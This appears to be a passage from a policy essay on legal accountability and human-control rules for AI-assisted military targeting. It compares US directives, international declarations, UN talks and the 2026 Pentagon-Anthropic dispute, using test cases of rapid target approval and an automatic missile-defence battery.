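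The case against the United States as a state is the easiest to make, because it doesn't require proving any individual guilty. It would be enough to show that US forces failed to make a feasible check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement from March 2026, says that the government would then owe full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The obstacle is finding a court that can hear the case. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only if it has jurisdiction over both.

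### Would anyone have been punished without AI?

American strikes decided by people have rarely led to prosecutions either. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. The military found that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar describes the resulting discipline as minimal. After a strike on a Syrian mosque killed 38 people, a UN commission concluded that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, but the United States did not find itself at fault.

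This record is evidence that the accountability problem predates AI. Humans made the mistakes at Kunduz and investigators could question them, yet almost nobody faced serious consequences. Anyone who opposes AI targeting because it would end accountability has to explain how much accountability exists without it.

The trouble lies partly in a lack of will to enforce the law and partly in the law itself. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is administrative and may never consider war crimes. US military law has no specific war crimes, so prosecutors must use ordinary offences such as murder, which fit targeting errors badly. Rona argues that the civilian War Crimes Act could apply, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not mention schools, so a court might well disagree. But the act sets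 no time limit for prosecuting crimes that cause death, so a future administration could test the argument.

AI could make enforcement harder if nobody can reconstruct why a model ranked a building highly. It could also make enforcement easier, because software can record which file an officer opened and for how long, while people forget or misremember what they saw, as the Vincennes crew did. Which happens will depend mostly on what armed forces require their suppliers to record and on who can read the records.

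### Logs, names, duties and compensation

Bo suggests better logging of decisions, including audit trails that nobody can secretly alter. At Minab, a log could show the date of the image on the reviewer's screen, how long the file was open and whether anyone dismissed a warning. That would fix the problem of proof, but it might also create a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on the last officer involved, since the log would record her clicks in great detail and omit the general's decision to give her a minute per target. A fair log would include who set the pace, the number of reviewers and the accuracy the force was prepared to accept. A secret log would do little for the victims' families, so an independent investigator would need access to it.

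Naming an approver for each target would stop people from assuming that somebody else had checked it. That officer should have the time and authority to refuse, because otherwise the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame. A more senior officer could also accept responsibility for the decision to use the system at all, after seeing its test results. As with the blank cheque, someone would have accepted responsibility in advance, but this would also answer Sparrow's complaint about fairness because she would have controlled the choice.

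Review duties would turn the vague standard of feasibility into specific rules that people can follow or break. For example, a rule might forbid strikes on fixed targets without an image from the past year and a search of public maps. An officer who ignored it would be much easier to charge with dereliction than one who failed to be careful enough. By September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A second program could catch errors that the first one missed, but not if both rely on the same database. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on targeting based solely on AI recommendations, but a force could comply by having an officer glance at each target.

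None of these measures changes what counts as a crime. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, propose making recklessness a basis for legal responsibility, which would cover a commander who knew that his target list was unreliable and used it anyway. It would not cover a commander who honestly did not know, so it would work best alongside a duty to check whether the list is reliable. The threat of prison might discourage officers from reporting their own errors, and armies need those reports to correct their databases. Protecting people who promptly report a mistake would reduce that risk.

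Compensation is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on finding a culprit. The United States has often made voluntary payments to victims without admitting wrongdoing, but Kumar notes that these do not aim to meet international standards for reparation. A binding duty to pay for every civilian killed by mistake would help families even when no individual was to blame, much as a drug company may have to pay for harm from a rare side effect. It could also change behaviour if the command that ordered the strike had to pay from its own budget. Suppose that checking 1,000 targets costs $50,000 and that the command owes $1 million for each wrongful death. The check would pay for itself if it had at least a 5 per cent chance of preventing one wrongful death.

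## What governments have promised about human control

A duty to check targets helps only if a rule requires it. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of military AI, in documents ranging from an internal American directive to draft text at the United Nations. Two cases help test the wording of these promises. In the first, an officer approves 50 machine-generated targets an hour, which gives her 72 seconds for each. In the second, a missile defence battery runs in automatic mode, selecting and firing at incoming missiles while its crew watches.

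### Directive 3000.09

The best-known rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds everyone in the department, but its leaders can rewrite it because it is a policy, not a law.

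According to Lawfare, the directive does not ban any weapons, though many people believe it does. It only determines which ones need extra review. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the basic requirement about human judgement.

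The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons again left "appropriate" levels of human judgement undefined, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity. The omission was deliberate. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the right level of judgement changes with the setting.

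The requirement also mainly concerns how weapons are designed. A weapon's design can allow careful judgement even when the commander's schedule leaves no time for it. The directive requires operators to use "appropriate care" and the services to certify their training, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

The directive's scope matters even more for command, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out planning software that only recommends targets. If a weapon includes the same functions, it counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review as long as an operator still selects the targets. The directive does not specify how much an operator has to contribute to have selected a target, so an officer who clicks "approve" 20 seconds after software finds a building would probably count as having selected it.

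An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of targets, such as every tank of one model. Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 40 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of some 560 square kilometres, compared with 35 square kilometres after five minutes. An approval that expired quickly would therefore keep the human decision much closer to what the drones attack.

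The 2023 wording may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Three days after the order, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The bill has no legal force unless it passes, but as law it would be harder for a defence secretary to change than the 2023 wording.

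### Orders to move faster

Other American documents from 2026 are mostly about adopting AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI acceleration strategy, issued in January, started a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy therefore covers the software that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out, but it sets no standard for how people should review that software's advice. In it, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

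The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, requires AI across the military and intelligence agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An agency could arguably meet that standard by correcting a target list after a bad strike. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but that passage covers obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention mistaken strikes. Even on those subjects, EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service". The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

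In September Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a later memo, it is to start operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

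Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mainly about building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange". It contains no promise about human judgement, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the weapons. But having many cheap drones would increase the pressure to delegate the approval of strikes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies can also set limits on military AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether they should. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It denied planning either excluded use, but insisted that a supplier should not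 decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use in Maven.

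Anthropic challenged the government in two lawsuits. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The dispute was still unresolved in June. By then, according to Puresource News, an anonymous site, the administration had issued a waiver letting the National Security Agency use one of Anthropic's models. If that is right, the government thought the model too useful to give up, despite the risk label.

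NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Many people saw the termination rule as a response to Anthropic, according to the introduction to an article by Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assessing the memorandum.

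The rule against blocking is easier to defend than the demand for any lawful use, because an army can't depend on software that a company might switch off during a battle. But a contract can rule out a use without giving the company the power to shut the software off. The better argument against Anthropic's terms is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. However, the developer may know more than the customer about how its model fails, which is the better argument for the terms. "Any lawful use" also gives little protection where the law is vague, and the government can rewrite the directive that fills some of the gaps.

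The dispute mattered less for targeting than the publicity suggested. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped an officer from approving 50 targets an hour, because a person would still have been involved in each strike. Anthropic also said its proposed terms would have allowed missile defence.

### Declarations and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It has no legal force, but it covers decision support as well as weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. A state could provide this training and still give those people only 72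 seconds per target.

France and other states, most of them European, issued the Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons in February 2025. They promised not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Because of the word "completely", almost any supervisor would be enough to keep the promise. Like the Political Declaration, it is a pledge and not a treaty.

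A treaty on autonomous weapons could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its expert group has spent years on a draft. As it stood in 2025, the draft covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. It called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, and for measures to reduce automation bias among operators.

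The draft's definition weakens that last measure because it excludes systems that wait for an officer's approval. Automation bias is a particular danger when a person has to accept or reject a machine's advice. The draft would therefore protect the crew of an automatic gun from trusting it too much, but not an officer reviewing a list of houses that a machine has recommended as targets.

The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They agreed only to keep talking. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked this one and that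 talks among the 128 countries will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement leaves open whether future measures would be legally binding.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was political and had no means of checking compliance. It covered only that decision, so software could still interpret the warning data or draft the options a leader saw.

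Guidance accompanying a 2024 Biden memorandum went further, barring American agencies from removing people from steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance. Under a defence law from December 2024, it is still US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out such a decision, but the principle as worded in that law does not cover the steps that inform the decision.

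Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent's version is far broader than the 2024 commitment, since it would cover every strike and perhaps every supply plan. It is also a much weaker promise, because without a text neither side can point to a breach. "Involved" could describe a general who approves each target or one who only switched the system on. With the 2024 commitment, each government can at least quote the other's words back to it.

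### Fifty approvals an hour

The pace in the first test case is realistic, since 20 officers sharing Maven's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would each have to make 50. The table shows how each text applies to the officer and to the missile battery.

| Text | Whom it binds | Covers decision support? | Officer, 50 targets an hour | Battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The Pentagon, as policy | Only as part of a weapon | Permits it, without senior review | Permits it, often without senior review |
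| NSPM-11 | US agencies, as policy | Yes | Permits it if the AI is controllable | Same |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | Permits it with trained staff | Same |
| Paris declaration | Nobody legally | Its main promise concerns weapons | Permits it | Permits it under supervision |
| UN draft, as of 2025 | Nobody, since states have not adopted it | No | Outside its definition | Covers it, and permits it within limits |
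| US-China statement, 2024 | Nobody legally | Only the nuclear decision itself | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| US-China agreement reported in 2026 | Nobody legally | Apparently | Permits it | Unclear |

None of the texts forbids what the officer is doing. A lawyer might argue that 72 seconds is too short for "appropriate" judgement about a house, but the commander could reply that the software lets her take longer and that the pace was an operational choice. A particular strike could still violate the law of war if she skipped a feasible check, but a court would usually consider that only after something had gone wrong.

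The Pentagon's definitions make this worse because, as Tan notes, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall. If an agent finds a target, picks a weapon, drafts the order and waits for one click, the Pentagon could treat it as office software, even though it has done most of a targeting staff's work.

### A battery in automatic mode

A battery that selects and fires at targets on its own counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if a crew supervises it. But a supervised battery is exempt from senior review if the crew can intervene, the targets are objects such as missiles and not people, and the battery is defending an occupied base or vehicle against an attack that is sudden or too large to handle one shot at a time. A related exemption covers the defence of drones and other unmanned vehicles. A battery that guarded an empty depot or ran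 unsupervised would normally need senior review.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises these definitions because a single weapon, such as the counter-rocket gun, can fit several of them. The directive partly addresses this problem by treating a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous when deciding whether it needs review.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, which creates a harder problem. A battery meant to shoot down missiles stays exempt even if its computer misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, as happened with the Patriot in 2003. Safeguards against that error have to come from the directive's testing rules and from local orders such as safe corridors.

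The agreement Bessent described might forbid the battery if "involved" meant approving each shot. Neither government is likely to read it that way, because they would then have to accept that some missiles get through.

Overall, the rules focus most on the air-defense battery, where the case for automation is strongest and the usual target is a missile, and require much less of the officer, whose mistakes can kill families in their homes.

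### Flexible wording or measurable duties

Flexible wording has advantages. A tank in the open takes much less checking than a house, so a single minimum review time would be too long for the tank or too short for the house. A crew with 50 seconds' warning of a missile could not comply with it. An enemy who learned the minimum could also exploit it, for instance by moving a launcher every nine minutes if approval took ten. Vague terms may also attract more signatures. Britain's formula, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as flexible as the American one.

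The main disadvantage is that the commander who wants more strikes also decides what is appropriate. An investigator can later disagree with that judgement but will struggle to show that anyone broke a rule.

Setting different minimum review times for different types of target would answer much of the case for flexibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force requires ten minutes for a building and one minute for a military vehicle in open country. If the 50 targets in an hour are 10 buildings and 40 vehicles, they need 140 minutes of review. One officer could not do that in an hour, but the force could keep its pace by adding two more.

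A minimum time is easy to evade. An officer could open three files at once, leave them on the screen for ten minutes while dividing her attention among them, and approve 18 buildings an hour. A limit of six buildings per reviewer per hour would prevent this. She could still follow both rules without thinking about the files, so a force would also have to test reviewers with planted errors and remove those who approve too many of them.

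Such numbers could go in each headquarters' standing orders instead of a treaty, where they would be hard to negotiate and harder to verify. The Cove has published five draft procedures for units that use AI targeting, to prompt this kind of work before formal doctrine is updated. A government could keep the numbers secret from its enemies and still show them to its own legislators and investigators.

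Directive 3000.09 shows that officials can write precise rules. Its exemption for missile defence specifies the kind of target, the kind of attack, what the weapon may defend and the need for a supervisor. The Pentagon could describe the officer's duties in the same detail, with an exception for sudden attacks. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, so it could correct any figures that proved wrong.
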